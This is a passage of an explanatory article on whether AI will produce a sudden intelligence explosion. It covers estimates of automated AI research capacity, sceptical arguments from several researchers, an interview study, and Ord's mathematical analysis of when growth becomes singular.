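The method comes from *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, an October 2025 analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Epoch AI itself estimated that OpenAI could deploy 7 million digital workers, but only for tasks that AI systems could already do.

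The estimate for researchers needs a much bigger assumption. Chan and colleagues openly assume that an AI system as skilled as an expert researcher would cost about as much to run as today's systems. This may be false, at least at first. Developers can often get better answers from a model by letting it "think" for longer, which uses more tokens, and the first systems to match experts may do so by thinking for a very long time. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which a system needs thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one second. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts, no more than the companies already have.

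The range from 2 million to 200 million doesn't cover that case. If expert work took 1,000 times as many tokens as the central estimate assumes, the 20 million researchers would shrink to 20,000. Forethought estimates that software improvements double the efficiency of running models about every six months. At that rate, developers would need five years to make up a factor of 1,000, though the 20,000 artificial researchers would presumably shorten the wait. Whether an explosion starts suddenly may therefore depend heavily on what the first expert-level systems cost to run.

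The figure of 500,000 tokens measures how much the models wrote during the runs, not whether they accomplished as much as a person would in a day. The calculation also includes all of OpenAI's capacity to run models, much of which presumably serves customers. But even a tenth of 20 million would be an enormous research staff, so this matters much less than the cost of expert-level work.

### Three feedback loops

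AI could improve more than software. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops that differ in speed and in how much they depend on the physical world.

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Physical requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research on algorithms, data and training | Training a new model, about three months | Existing computers and electricity |
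| Chip technology | Research and design at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Adapting factories and making enough of the new chips, many months | Laboratory experiments and existing factories |
| Chip production | Mining, transport, and building and running chip factories | Building new factories, years | Robots, raw materials and new factories |

Proponents of this view expect AI to take over software research first, because the work happens entirely on computers and AI companies can record how their own staff do it. Chip research also involves a lot of thinking that AI could take over, but experienced engineers teach apprentices much of what they know without writing it down, and the experiments need real materials. Chip production would probably come last because it requires advanced robots, and robotics has progressed relatively slowly.

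The loops would add to one another. If better software alone were not enough for an explosion, adding better chips might be, and if not, robots could still build more factories. Davidson and colleagues give very rough odds that each loop would keep accelerating on its own, without obstacles such as regulation or war: 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. Production gets the highest figure because twice as many robots can build roughly twice as many new robots, as long as raw materials last.

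These odds are awkward for anyone who expects a sudden singularity. The loop that could move fastest is the one they think least likely to sustain itself, and the one most likely to do so has to wait years for each new factory. Davidson and colleagues find three scenarios fairly plausible:

- In the gradual scenario, software and chip design are not enough, and the explosion begins at about the pace of AI progress in 2020–2024. It becomes extremely fast only later, once robots are also building chip factories.
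- In the bumpy scenario, software improves about a thousandfold in a rapid burst and then slows down. The hardware loops start a second, slower acceleration later.
- In the rapid scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI systems find ways to shorten the delays in hardware.

Only the rapid scenario resembles a single moment, and even that takes months. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* discussed a "fast takeoff" from human-level AI to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days. Davidson and colleagues consider this very unlikely now, because computing power is limited and a new model takes months to train.

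### The frictions that its supporters concede

Chan and colleagues list four things that could slow or stop the software loop, even with a workforce of millions.

1. **Diminishing returns.** Researchers make the easy discoveries first, so each further step takes more work. Additional researchers may also duplicate one another's efforts or have to wait for results they need. Phil Trammell, in a July 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page, argues that limits on dividing up research and putting the pieces back together could hold back even millions of artificial researchers.
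2. **Compute and data.** Researchers need computers to run their experiments and data to train their models. Hiring more researchers supplies neither.
3. **Tasks that are hard to automate.** If AI did 95 percent of a job instantly and people still had to do the rest at their old speed, the whole job would go only 20 times faster.
4. **Processes that take time.** A long training run can last three months or more, and a brilliant staff has to wait for it just like a mediocre one.

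They think the loop could overcome all four, but they acknowledge there is little direct evidence for some, especially the last two.

### What is left for information

On this view, the research staff produces data as well as using it. Forethought counts data as part of software, together with algorithms and training methods. Suppose AI researchers write a million new mathematics problems, along with a program that checks the answers. Developers can use these for reinforcement learning, so the researchers have created useful training data without adding to the world's supply of human writing. Davidson and colleagues therefore include synthetic data, which AI systems generate, in the software loop.

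This view conflicts with the informational view. In Kurzweil's history of the universe, better ways to store and process information come first, and greater intelligence follows. Chalmers points out that his own argument doesn't require intelligence to be information-processing. Someone could accept the whole case for automated research while rejecting Kurzweil's theory of history.

But research needs information in the stricter sense of something that reduces uncertainty. A researcher who changes a training method usually doesn't know whether the change will help, and runs an experiment to find out. Clark describes much of modern science as choosing a direction, running experiments to generate "empirical information" and checking the results. A larger staff can think of more experiments and choose better ones, but it still has to learn how they turn out.

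AI research can get feedback unusually quickly because its experiments run on computers. An AI system can change some code, run it and often see fairly soon whether the result is faster or more accurate. A biologist may have to wait for cells to grow or patients to recover, and the results may still be unclear. Twenty million AI biologists could propose a vast number of drugs in an afternoon, but they would still lack information about which ones work.

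## The view that there will be no singular moment

Most people who reject a singular moment expect AI to have large effects, but they deny that a runaway machine intelligence would cause them all at once. Their reasons differ, so an answer to one often doesn't address the others.

### Faster research without superintelligence

The statistician David Donoho gives information a central role in explaining recent AI progress and does not appeal to superintelligence. In *Data Science at the Singularity*, Donoho (2023) accepts that something important changed in the 2010s, when computers rapidly became good at recognising images, translating and playing Go. But he thinks "AI Singularity" is the wrong name for it. In his account, machine-learning researchers sped up because they could now reproduce one another's results with almost no effort, a condition he calls "frictionless reproducibility" and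 divides into three components.

| Component | What researchers share | What happens without it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Datasets that anyone can download | Nobody can test a new method on the same data as the old one | Clinical research on private patient records |
| Code | Complete programs that others can run again | Rivals learn who won but can't build on the winning method | The $1 million Netflix Challenge |
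| Challenges | A defined task, a numerical score and a public ranking | Researchers have no common target | Exploratory data analysis, in which people look for patterns without a fixed task |

With all three in place, a researcher who sees a new record on a public ranking can download the winning program, run it within minutes, change one thing and post a new score. Other researchers then do the same with her program. In fields without this arrangement, such as cognitive science, she might spend weeks looking for undocumented steps and never find out whether the original result was real. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) cites a large replication study in which 38 percent of the code was unusable and only 31 percent of the analyses could be reproduced.

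This change is information-driven in the strict sense that every score on a public ranking reduces other researchers' uncertainty about what works. One team's experiment can inform thousands of people without any of them having to become more intelligent. How fast results spread matters here, whereas Kurzweil's theory is about ever better ways to store and process information.

Donoho keeps the word "singularity" but gives it a milder meaning. He borrows Kurzweil's idea that a singularity arrives when the time between notable events drops to zero, and applies it to the effort of reproducing a result. He also points out that in some branches of mathematics a singularity is just a break in behaviour, such as a function's jump from −1 to 1, even if the function never becomes infinite.

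Reducing the time spent reproducing earlier work to zero has a limited effect on the pace of research. Suppose a project requires two months to reproduce earlier work and one month to test a new idea. Eliminating the first step makes research three times faster, but no further gain can come from that step. Donoho's own example of the COVID-19 vaccines shows the same limit. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus in mid-January 2020 and soon had vaccine candidates, but regulation and manufacturing still took most of a year.

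Donoho expects further gains from automation. A program can take an existing method, add a step before or after it, or vary its settings, and keep whichever version scores best. He thinks this might cause a very sudden rise in performance in some fields. But he doubts that it would lead to Good's ultraintelligent machine, because it would only "painlessly and rapidly mine out the value of each human-supplied idea". Clark describes much the same routine but concludes that it could take AI a long way without many new ideas.

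Later events fit Donoho's account poorly. In 2023 he thought that making models bigger was unlikely to improve them as much in the next decade as it had in the last, and that open research would keep catching up with secretive companies. Since then the companies have kept spending more and their models have kept improving, while the leading companies mostly keep their data and code private. A defender could answer that employees still share everything inside each company, but artificial researchers could do the same, and a workforce of millions that reproduced each result instantly would make an intelligence explosion more likely.

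Public rankings can also mislead. The computer scientist Jessica Hullman says in Andrew Gelman's blog post *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity* (2024) that it is hard to tell how much apparent progress is overfitting, where methods suit the standard tests but not the wider world. She had just seen a graph showing that one measure of resistance to deliberately misleading inputs had barely improved in seven or eight years.

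### Many minds instead of one

In the *Science* article *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), who all belong to a research team at Google, regard intelligence as plural and social. They call the usual picture of the singularity, which has a single enormous mind at its centre, "almost certainly wrong in its most fundamental assumption". Because a person's abilities already depend on language, institutions and other people's discoveries, they find it unclear what "human level" means for a single machine.

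Proponents of this view argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of combining minds. Language let knowledge accumulate over generations, and writing and bureaucracy let groups coordinate over longer periods than any member could. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand the accounts' role in the wider economy, but the system still worked. They expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with even more AI agents.

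Their most direct evidence comes from reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Two of the three co-wrote a study of two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and found that the steps often resemble a discussion in which different voices propose ideas, object to them and check them. When the researchers strengthened this pattern, they concluded that it contributes to the models' higher accuracy on hard problems. Even training that rewards only correct answers makes the pattern more common.

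This is good evidence that argument improves reasoning, but weaker evidence against a single powerful mind, since each of these models is a single system that apparently gets some of the benefits of a group.

Even if intelligence is always social, a singular moment would not require a single mind. Forethought describes a workforce of millions of artificial researchers, which is itself a society. Evans and colleagues themselves note that an AI agent can copy itself, give each copy part of a task and combine the results. Human societies grow slowly because people take years to raise and educate, but a society of software could double in size as soon as enough computers were available. Past transitions are therefore a poor guide to how fast it could grow.

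Evans and colleagues therefore argue against one kind of singularity, but not against rapid change. They say that intelligence will become "radically more powerful" and that, in one sense, the explosion has already begun. They want people to build institutions, comparable to courts and markets, in which AI agents check one another. If powerful AI can't work well without such institutions, having to build them might slow progress. But Evans and colleagues present them mainly as something society needs, and a company in a hurry could try to do without them.

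### Intelligence and its environment

The AI researcher François Chollet made a related argument in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, an essay he wrote before ChatGPT existed. He argued that intelligence is a fit between a mind, a body and a set of problems, and doesn't exist apart from them. A human brain in an octopus's body would probably not do very well. Children who grow up without human contact don't acquire ordinary human abilities, even though their brains are human. Most of our problem-solving ability lies outside our heads, in books, tools and other people, so a better brain alone would soon be limited by its surroundings.

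Chollet supported this with a theorem that no problem-solving method beats chance when its results are averaged over every possible problem. The theorem is correct, but the average includes problems with no pattern. A superintelligence would only have to do well on the problems our world contains, which have a great deal in common.

The argument about surroundings is harder to dismiss, but developers have since partly worked around it by training AI systems on a large share of what civilisation has written down. Evans and colleagues describe this material as "the accumulated output of human social cognition". A new model therefore starts with much of the external knowledge that Chollet said an isolated brain would lack. It can also use software tools and search the internet. The relevant environment for AI research consists largely of computers, which a company can let its systems use directly.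 Chollet's argument is stronger in medicine or manufacturing, where much of what matters has never been written down.

In 2019 Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, and he published a set of visual puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, to test this. AI systems did badly on the original puzzles for years and now do very well. They have clearly become better at solving unfamiliar problems, but success on puzzles that come with their own examples is weak evidence of how a system would cope in a hospital.

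His other main argument was that self-improving systems already exist and don't explode. Science produces better instruments and computers, which help produce more science, yet he judged its progress to be roughly linear even though the number of scientists has grown exponentially. Supporters of an explosion can reply that science has never been able to manufacture scientists.

### Whether anyone has justified the growth assumptions

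Thorstad argues that supporters of an intelligence explosion make a very strong claim about growth without giving strong enough reasons for it, though he doesn't say that an explosion is physically impossible. To show how strong the claim can be, he describes a model of Bostrom's in which machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its original level after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Ord has since examined the conditions under which equations of this kind reach infinity. Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt the growth claim.

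Growth that keeps accelerating over many orders of magnitude would be highly unusual, so claiming it will happen requires extraordinary evidence, not just a showing that nothing rules it out. Thorstad cites as a warning the population model that reached infinity by 2026, but population growth also shows that acceleration can continue for decades before it stops. A smaller explosion would also seem less extraordinary, and fitting several years of progress into a few months is a much more modest claim than Bostrom's curve.

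Good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s drug companies got more than forty approved drugs for each billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research, and by the 2000s they got less than one. He also cites computer chips, whose transistor counts doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014. Research productivity fell by a factor of eighteen over that time, and the doublings continued only because research increased enormously.

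The chip example is weaker evidence against an explosion than it seems. Those 43 years contain about 21 doublings, so each doubling needed only about 15 percent more research than the last. In Eth and Davidson's simple model, progress fizzles out when each doubling needs more than twice as much research as the last. If chips could have done chip research, and twice as many transistors had meant twice as many researchers, progress would have sped up enormously. Both sides agree that research gets harder, but the history of chips can't settle whether an artificial workforce in AI software would grow fast enough to compensate.

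A bottleneck limits how much research as a whole can speed up, just as hard-to-automate tasks do. In Thorstad's example, the limit is a tenfold speedup. He concludes that one bottleneck would be enough to "halt" an intelligence explosion, but a limit on speed doesn't mean that progress would stop. Research going ten times faster would do five years' work in six months. That would be an intelligence explosion by Chan and colleagues' definition, although it would fall far short of the growth Thorstad argues against.

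**Physical limits slow progress.** Packing more transistors onto a chip makes it harder to cool, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. These problems matter less for a software-driven intelligence explosion, which would run on existing computers. Thorstad adds that if algorithms are already close to the best possible, there is little room to improve them. This seems unlikely for AI so far, given Forethought's estimate of how fast software efficiency is rising, but nobody knows how much room is left.

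**Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power.** The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had risen in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent, which few people believe. Thorstad also cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration. In each field, computing power grew exponentially, but performance improved at best linearly.

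However, a straight line can be an effect of the scale. Chess players use Elo ratings, on which a lead of 400 points gives a player about ten-to-one odds and a lead of 800 points about a hundred to one. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Thorstad invites supporters to name a plausible measure of performance that grows exponentially, and a candidate has appeared since he wrote. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task they can complete, judged by how long the task takes a skilled person, and this length has doubled many times. But computing power was growing exponentially too, so even this measure doesn't show that performance grew faster than the resources used to achieve it. It also isn't obvious that a system that can do a task twice as long is twice as intelligent.

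Thorstad also objects to an argument in favour, Chalmers's example of Alan Turing. He says the example comes from the earliest days of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas, so it can't show that progress would continue at the same rate. He adds that it confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but designed no computers.

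Bostrom's argument rests on a formula:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is the effort each further improvement takes. An intelligence explosion requires optimisation power to stay high and recalcitrance to stay low. Bostrom suggests, for example, that an AI could improve quickly by learning from a much larger library. Thorstad agrees, but sees no reason why such gains would last long enough to produce superintelligence.

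These are good objections to Chalmers and Bostrom. The newer case for automated research depends less on either of them, and its proponents try to measure how quickly research gets harder, which is the kind of evidence Thorstad asked for. Most of that work appeared after he published his article in 2024. His 2022 working paper called the growth assumptions "implausible", while the published abstract calls them "undersupported". The article still says it should be uncontroversial that the singularity hypothesis is false, but his five reasons don't establish that much.

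### AI as a normal technology

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI may become far more capable but argue that its effects would still take decades. By "normal" they mean that AI would spread as electricity and the internet did, through people and organisations that change at their own pace. They count both of those as normal technologies, so the term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

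People who expect no singular moment separate several steps that discussions of a singularity tend to treat as one. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start to use the products, and organisations then rearrange their work to take advantage of them. The last step can be slow, as it was with electric power. The first factory owners to buy electric motors often just put one where the steam engine had been, and gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners had given each machine its own motor and redesigned the building around the flow of work.

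Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress to be even slower where mistakes are dangerous. A hospital has to try a system under supervision, wait for the results and correct what goes wrong, because it can't tell from a test score whether the system is safe for its patients. A cleverer model might make fewer mistakes, but doctors and regulators would still want evidence of that from real patients.

One possible reply is that AI could help with its own adoption. Factories had to be reorganised around the electric motor, but an AI system that could do everything a remote employee does might fit into the job as it stands. Narayanan and Kapoor have accepted part of this argument. Later in 2025, they wrote a joint article with several of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research leads rapidly to superintelligence. Both groups agreed that an AI with very broad human-level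 abilities would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. They still disagree, mainly about whether it will arrive soon.

Another reply is that an intelligence explosion wouldn't have to wait for hospitals and factories to adopt AI. A company could use its best systems for its own research and sell weaker ones to everyone else. People outside the company might then notice little until the systems were far more capable, although the systems' effects on the wider world would still depend on the factors Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

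### What 25 researchers told interviewers

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked researchers about this possibility, among others. They invited 182 people and interviewed the 25 who agreed in August and September 2025. Seven had written relevant papers, eight had taken part in relevant conference workshops, and ten came through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and five came from other companies or non-profits.

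Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewers asked how AI would speed up AI research, whether the process would reinforce itself, whether an intelligence explosion would follow and what might prevent it. They also asked about risks, regulation and whether companies would keep systems capable of AI research to themselves. Of the 20 people who gave a clear answer to that last question, half thought companies would keep the systems to themselves and a fifth thought companies would release them.

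Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but in 16 interviews participants raised technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven brought up limits on computing power, and five brought up limits on data. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. A PhD student argued that truly original ideas are hard to automate because even experts can't recognise them in advance.

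The clearest division was between companies and universities. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvement, while academics more often saw major obstacles. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and one company researcher thought the change would be "much more gradual" than talk of an explosion suggests.

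Each group had an explanation for the other's views. A former company researcher said that people inside the labs had watched systems improve and had seen one sceptical argument after another turn out to be false. Sceptics answered that the companies need investors and so have a reason to exaggerate. Some participants said that companies attract people who already believe in rapid progress, and one said that academics who raise the subject risk being taken for cranks. All of these explanations could be true. The failure of past sceptical arguments is a reason to be careful about predicting that AI will stop improving, but it doesn't show that the improvement will become self-sustaining.

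The interviews help explain why researchers disagree, but they can't show what share of the field holds each view. Even a random sample of 25 would have a margin of error of up to about 20 percentage points, and this sample was not random. Only about one in seven of those invited took part, and recruitment favoured people who had already thought about self-improving AI.

The counts are also rough, because one researcher, working alone, sorted the interviews into themes, and an AI system classified many of the participants' positions. One passage in the paper says that all but one participant accepted that AI could improve itself autonomously, while another says that two clearly dismissed the idea. The interviewers' definition of an intelligence explosion also required exponential growth, so a participant could expect an explosion in that sense and still reject a mathematical singularity.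 Field and colleagues say that they make no definitive claim about a consensus among AI researchers.

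## When growth is singular in the mathematical sense

Growth is singular in the mathematical sense if capability passes every finite level before a particular date. Several recent models of automated AI research produce growth curves like this, and Ord examined how far that result depends on the choice of equations. He found that singular growth is much harder to achieve than the models imply, because they leave out the time that each round of improvement takes.

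### The basic equation

Let *A* be some measure of how capable an AI system is. Economists often represent a feedback loop with the equation

d*A*/d*t* = *kAᵖ*.

The left-hand side is the speed at which *A* rises, and *k* sets the general pace. The growth exponent *p* determines how strongly the speed depends on the current level of *A*. If *A* doubles, the speed stays the same when *p* = 0, doubles when *p* = 1 and quadruples when *p* = 2.

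When *p* = 1, each doubling is twice as big a step as the last but happens at twice the speed, so every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. When *p* = 2, each step is again twice as big but the speed is four times as high, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first takes a year, the rest take half a year, a quarter of a year and so on, and the infinite series adds up to two years. The growth is singular because *A* passes every finite level in under two years.

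Any *p* above 1 has this effect, although the date may be a long way off. With *p* = 1.1, each doubling takes about 93 percent as long as the last, and all of them together take about fifteen times as long as the first. Values between 0 and 1 give growth faster than linear but slower than exponential.

The economic models of automated AI research reduce to this equation if compute stays fixed, and *p* then depends on how quickly discoveries get harder. In those models *A* is usually the efficiency of AI software, so Ord says they describe a "labour explosion". He treats them as something of a lower bound because they leave out the growth of intelligence itself.

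With this equation, all growth that is faster than exponential is singular. Other reasonable equations allow faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity, so acceleration alone doesn't show that a singularity is approaching.

### Between exponential and singular growth

Suppose that the speed of improvement depends on *A* in some other way, and write it as d*A*/d*t* = *f*(*A*). The time needed for a small gain is the size of the gain divided by the speed, just as the time for a short stretch of road is its length divided by the speed of the car. Adding up these times, from the starting level *A*₀ upwards without end, gives the date of the singularity:

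*t*\* = ∫ d*A*/*f*(*A*), taken from *A*₀ to infinity.

Growth is singular if this total is finite. If the total is infinite, *A* may still rise very fast, but it is finite on every date. Ord adds the condition that *f*(*A*) must be positive at every level from *A*₀ up, since otherwise growth would stall.

The most useful example is d*A*/d*t* = *A* log *A*. The logarithm of *A* goes up by the same amount each time *A* doubles, so the percentage growth rate goes up by the same amount too. It eventually exceeds any fixed percentage, which makes the growth super-exponential. But the doublings don't get shorter fast enough for a singularity. If *A* starts at 2, the tenth doubling takes about a tenth of a time unit and the hundredth takes about a hundredth. The sum

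1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …

has no limit, because 1/3 and 1/4 add up to more than 1/2, the next four terms add up to more than 1/2, and so do the next eight. Infinitely many doublings would therefore take forever.

In this model, *A* is squared over each period of equal length. Starting from 2, it grows to 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and, after five periods, more than 4 billion. Someone living through this might well call it a singularity in the historical sense, but *A* remains finite at every finite time.

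| Speed of improvement, *f*(*A*) | How *A* grows | Singular? |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | In a straight line | No |
| √*A* | With the square of time | No |
| *A* | Exponentially | No |
| *A* log *A* | Doubly exponentially | No |
| *A* (log *A*)² | Past every level by a finite date | Yes |
| *A* to the power 1.001 | Past every level by a finite date | Yes |
| *A*² | Past every level by a finite date | Yes |

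Ord gives a plausible way to get *A* log *A*, in which *A* is the number of artificial researchers and each one becomes slightly more productive as the total grows, because researchers learn a little from one another's work. If that benefit rises with the logarithm of the total, the equation follows. This is also the equation Kurzweil preferred.

Still, the table shows only a narrow range between exponential and singular growth. Squaring the logarithm is enough to make growth singular again, and any tendency for ideas to get harder to find could push growth away from a singularity. Ord says this intermediate kind of growth would be little more than an interesting footnote if AI improved continuously.

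### Improvement in rounds

In the equations so far, every sliver of progress immediately speeds up the next one. AI companies can't work like that. A model takes months to train, and it can't help design its successor until it exists. Improvement comes in rounds, each of which adds some amount to the level that the last round reached:

new *A* = old *A* + *f*(old *A*).

Suppose *f*(*A*) = *A*², with *A* starting at 1 and time in years. If improvement is continuous, *A* equals 1/(1 − *t*), which reaches 10 after about eleven months and infinity after twelve. If improvement instead comes in yearly rounds, *A* is 2 after the first year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, 3,263,442.

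This is still much faster than exponential growth. But only five rounds fit into five years, and each adds a finite amount, so *A* can't be infinite at the end. A steeper *f* would not change that, because as long as rounds have some minimum length, only a finite number can take place before any given date.

Singular growth therefore requires the rounds themselves to shrink towards nothing. Ord calls the length of a round the "generation time", a term he takes from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. He proves that growth in rounds is singular if and only if it meets two conditions:

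- The generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a limited period.
- The gains add up to infinity, so that the rounds don't merely approach some fixed level.

Meeting one condition can't make up for failing the other. Suppose the rounds last 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year and so on, and each round multiplies *A* by 2 to the power *A*. Starting from 1, *A* becomes 2, then 8, then 2,048, then a number with 620 digits. There is still no singularity, because the rounds take infinitely long in total. Now suppose the *n*th round takes 1/*n*^1.01 years, which is barely shorter, and adds only 1/*n* to *A*. The rounds now take about 101 years in total, while the sum of the gains grows without limit, so *A* becomes infinite at the end of that period.

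The two examples are artificial, but they show that a shrinking doubling time, which is evidence of super-exponential growth, does not by itself make growth singular. This matters because people who look for signs of an explosion usually ask how quickly capability doubles. In the yearly rounds that took *A* from 1 to 3,263,442, the doubling time fell from twelve months in the first year to about one month in the fifth, and it would keep falling towards zero. The growth is still not singular because the rounds never got shorter, and only a shrinking generation time can make growth singular.

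The theorem's lesson also holds when research has no clear rounds, as may be the case at a company that improves its tools every week through many overlapping projects. Ord models this with a continuous equation in which the speed of improvement depends on how capable AI was some time ago. If that delay is fixed, singular growth is again impossible. It becomes possible only if the delay shrinks quickly towards zero.

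Some feedback loops in AI are already short. An AI system can rewrite its own scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, within seconds. Better methods for training a model from scratch take months, and a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. Ord expects the fast loops to run out of improvements quickly if the slower parts stay the same, since there is a limit to how much a better scaffold can help an unchanged model. He thinks AI could make many of these loops substantially shorter, but that each would have some minimum length.

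### Solomonoff's machines

The simplest example of shrinking rounds comes from Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. In Ord's streamlined version, computing speed doubles every two years while people do the research. Then machines take over. The next doubling takes two years, after which the machines think twice as fast and need only one year for the one after that. They need half a year for the next, and so on:

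2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years.

Both of Ord's conditions hold here, because the times add up to four years and the speed doubles without limit.

Solomonoff's own model was about money and numbers of machines. He assumed that the cost of computing normally halved every four years, that the rate of improvement was proportional to the size of the computer science community, and that someone spent a fixed sum each year on adding artificial members to it. Improvement would therefore be twice as fast once there were as many artificial members as human ones. He estimated that 10,000 machines with the power of a human brain would cost $100 million by about 2025. With $10 million a year to spend, the equations reached infinity after about eleven years.

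He did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean that the equations no longer hold, and he thought the weak point was the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. Another weak point is his model's assumption that a community of a given size always makes progress at the same rate, no matter how many of the easy ideas it has used up.

The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that speed doesn't have to double with each generation for the total design time to be finite. Suppose the *n*th generation of machines is *n*² times as fast as the first and takes correspondingly less time to design the next. If the first generation takes two years, the total is 2 + 2/4 + 2/9 + 2/16 + ..., or about 3.3 years. If the *n*th generation is only *n* times as fast, the total is 2 + 2/2 + 2/3 + 2/4 + ..., which grows without limit. Moravec eventually found that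 the dividing line between finite and infinite totals lies just above *n* log *n*, very close to the border in Ord's continuous equations.

Now suppose a doubling can never take less than one month. This is a generous assumption, because designing and making new chips would take far longer today. The first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, which comes to 46.5 months. If the halving continued, the next would take about three weeks, but under this limit it takes a month, and so does every doubling after it.

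| Months since the start | Speed with no minimum | Speed with a one-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2 | 2 |
| 36 | 4 | 4 |
| 42 | 8 | 8 |
| 45 | 16 | 16 |
| 46.5 | 32 | 32 |
| 48 | Infinite | 64 |
| 60 | No value | 262,144 |

From month 46.5 the growth is only exponential, but its twelve doublings a year still amount to a 4,096-fold annual improvement.

The singular stage contributes little of the total speedup. It lasts nearly four years and makes the machines 32 times as fast, while the exponential stage multiplies their speed by about another 8,000 in little more than a year. A shorter minimum doubling time doesn't add much to the singular stage. If a doubling could take as little as one day, the stage would contain ten doublings instead of five and make the machines about a thousand times as fast. In this model each round shortens only as much as the machines speed up, so the singular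 stage can't increase their speed by a much larger factor than it shortens the rounds. For the pace of change, how short the rounds can get therefore matters at least as much as whether growth is singular before they reach that minimum.

### Phases and ceilings

Ord thinks a real intelligence explosion might go through the same stages, with a slowdown at the end:

1. While people do the research, capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
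2. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls and growth becomes super-exponential.
3. The generation time reaches its minimum. Fully automated research continues at a fast but steady exponential pace.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

This sequence assumes that each round improves AI by a fixed percentage, which Ord considers plausible. If each round instead added a fixed amount, growth in the third stage would be linear. If the percentage kept rising, growth would stay super-exponential even if every round took the same time.

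A standard equation for the last stage is d*A*/d*t* = *kA*(1 − *A*/*K*), where *K* is the ceiling. When *A* is 1 percent of *K*, the relative growth rate is only 1 percent lower than it would be without a ceiling, a difference few people would notice. When *A* reaches half of *K*, the relative growth rate is half what it would be without a ceiling. Equations for super-exponential growth can include the same kind of correction.

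Several things could set the ceiling. Neural networks may fall far short of the best possible algorithms, and silicon chips may fall far short of what physics allows. Training data may lack whole kinds of information. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, would lose at a sufficiently unfair game and could not predict a chaotic system far ahead. The first AI system to enter the loop may have some weakness that stops the process much earlier. An explosion could therefore end well below the limits of intelligence and need not produce an all-knowing machine.

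Singular models can still be useful over a limited period. Bacteria in a dish can't multiply forever, but exponential growth describes their first day very well. In the same way, a hyperbola could describe an intelligence explosion better than an exponential for a while, and it could explain why progress keeps accelerating. The economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that over the past million years, the human population's percentage growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size. That is singular growth with *p* = 2, and it held for a very long time before it failed. Solomonoff likewise ignored the infinity in his own model and used the model to predict that the research community would grow at least a hundredfold in the eleven years before that point.

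### How the choice of measure matters

So far *A* has been a number without a unit, and it is hard to find a good unit for actual AI systems. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius always represents the same amount of warming. Without such a measure, exponential improvement in AI may be more a result of the chosen scale than of how AI is changing.

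Chess ratings show the problem, since a steady rise in Elo rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Singular growth is less sensitive to the choice of scale. If the odds went to infinity by a certain date, the rating would too, because it is the logarithm of the odds, and the logarithm of a number grows without limit when the number does. So people who disagree about whether to use a quantity or its logarithm can still agree on whether it has a singularity.

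That agreement ends when one of the measures has a maximum. Engineers often measure reliability by the average time between failures. An AI system might make one mistake every hundred tasks, then one every thousand, then one every million, and finally none. Its average time between failures would have gone to infinity, but its share of correct answers would have risen only from 99 to 100 percent. Ord compares this to the edge of a black hole. The first mathematical description of black holes contained an infinity there, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from the coordinates and that nothing physical becomes infinite there.

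### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), is the most widely quoted measure of AI progress, and it has the same weakness. METR times professionals with about five years of experience on average as they do a large set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs an AI system on each task six times and fits a curve showing how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

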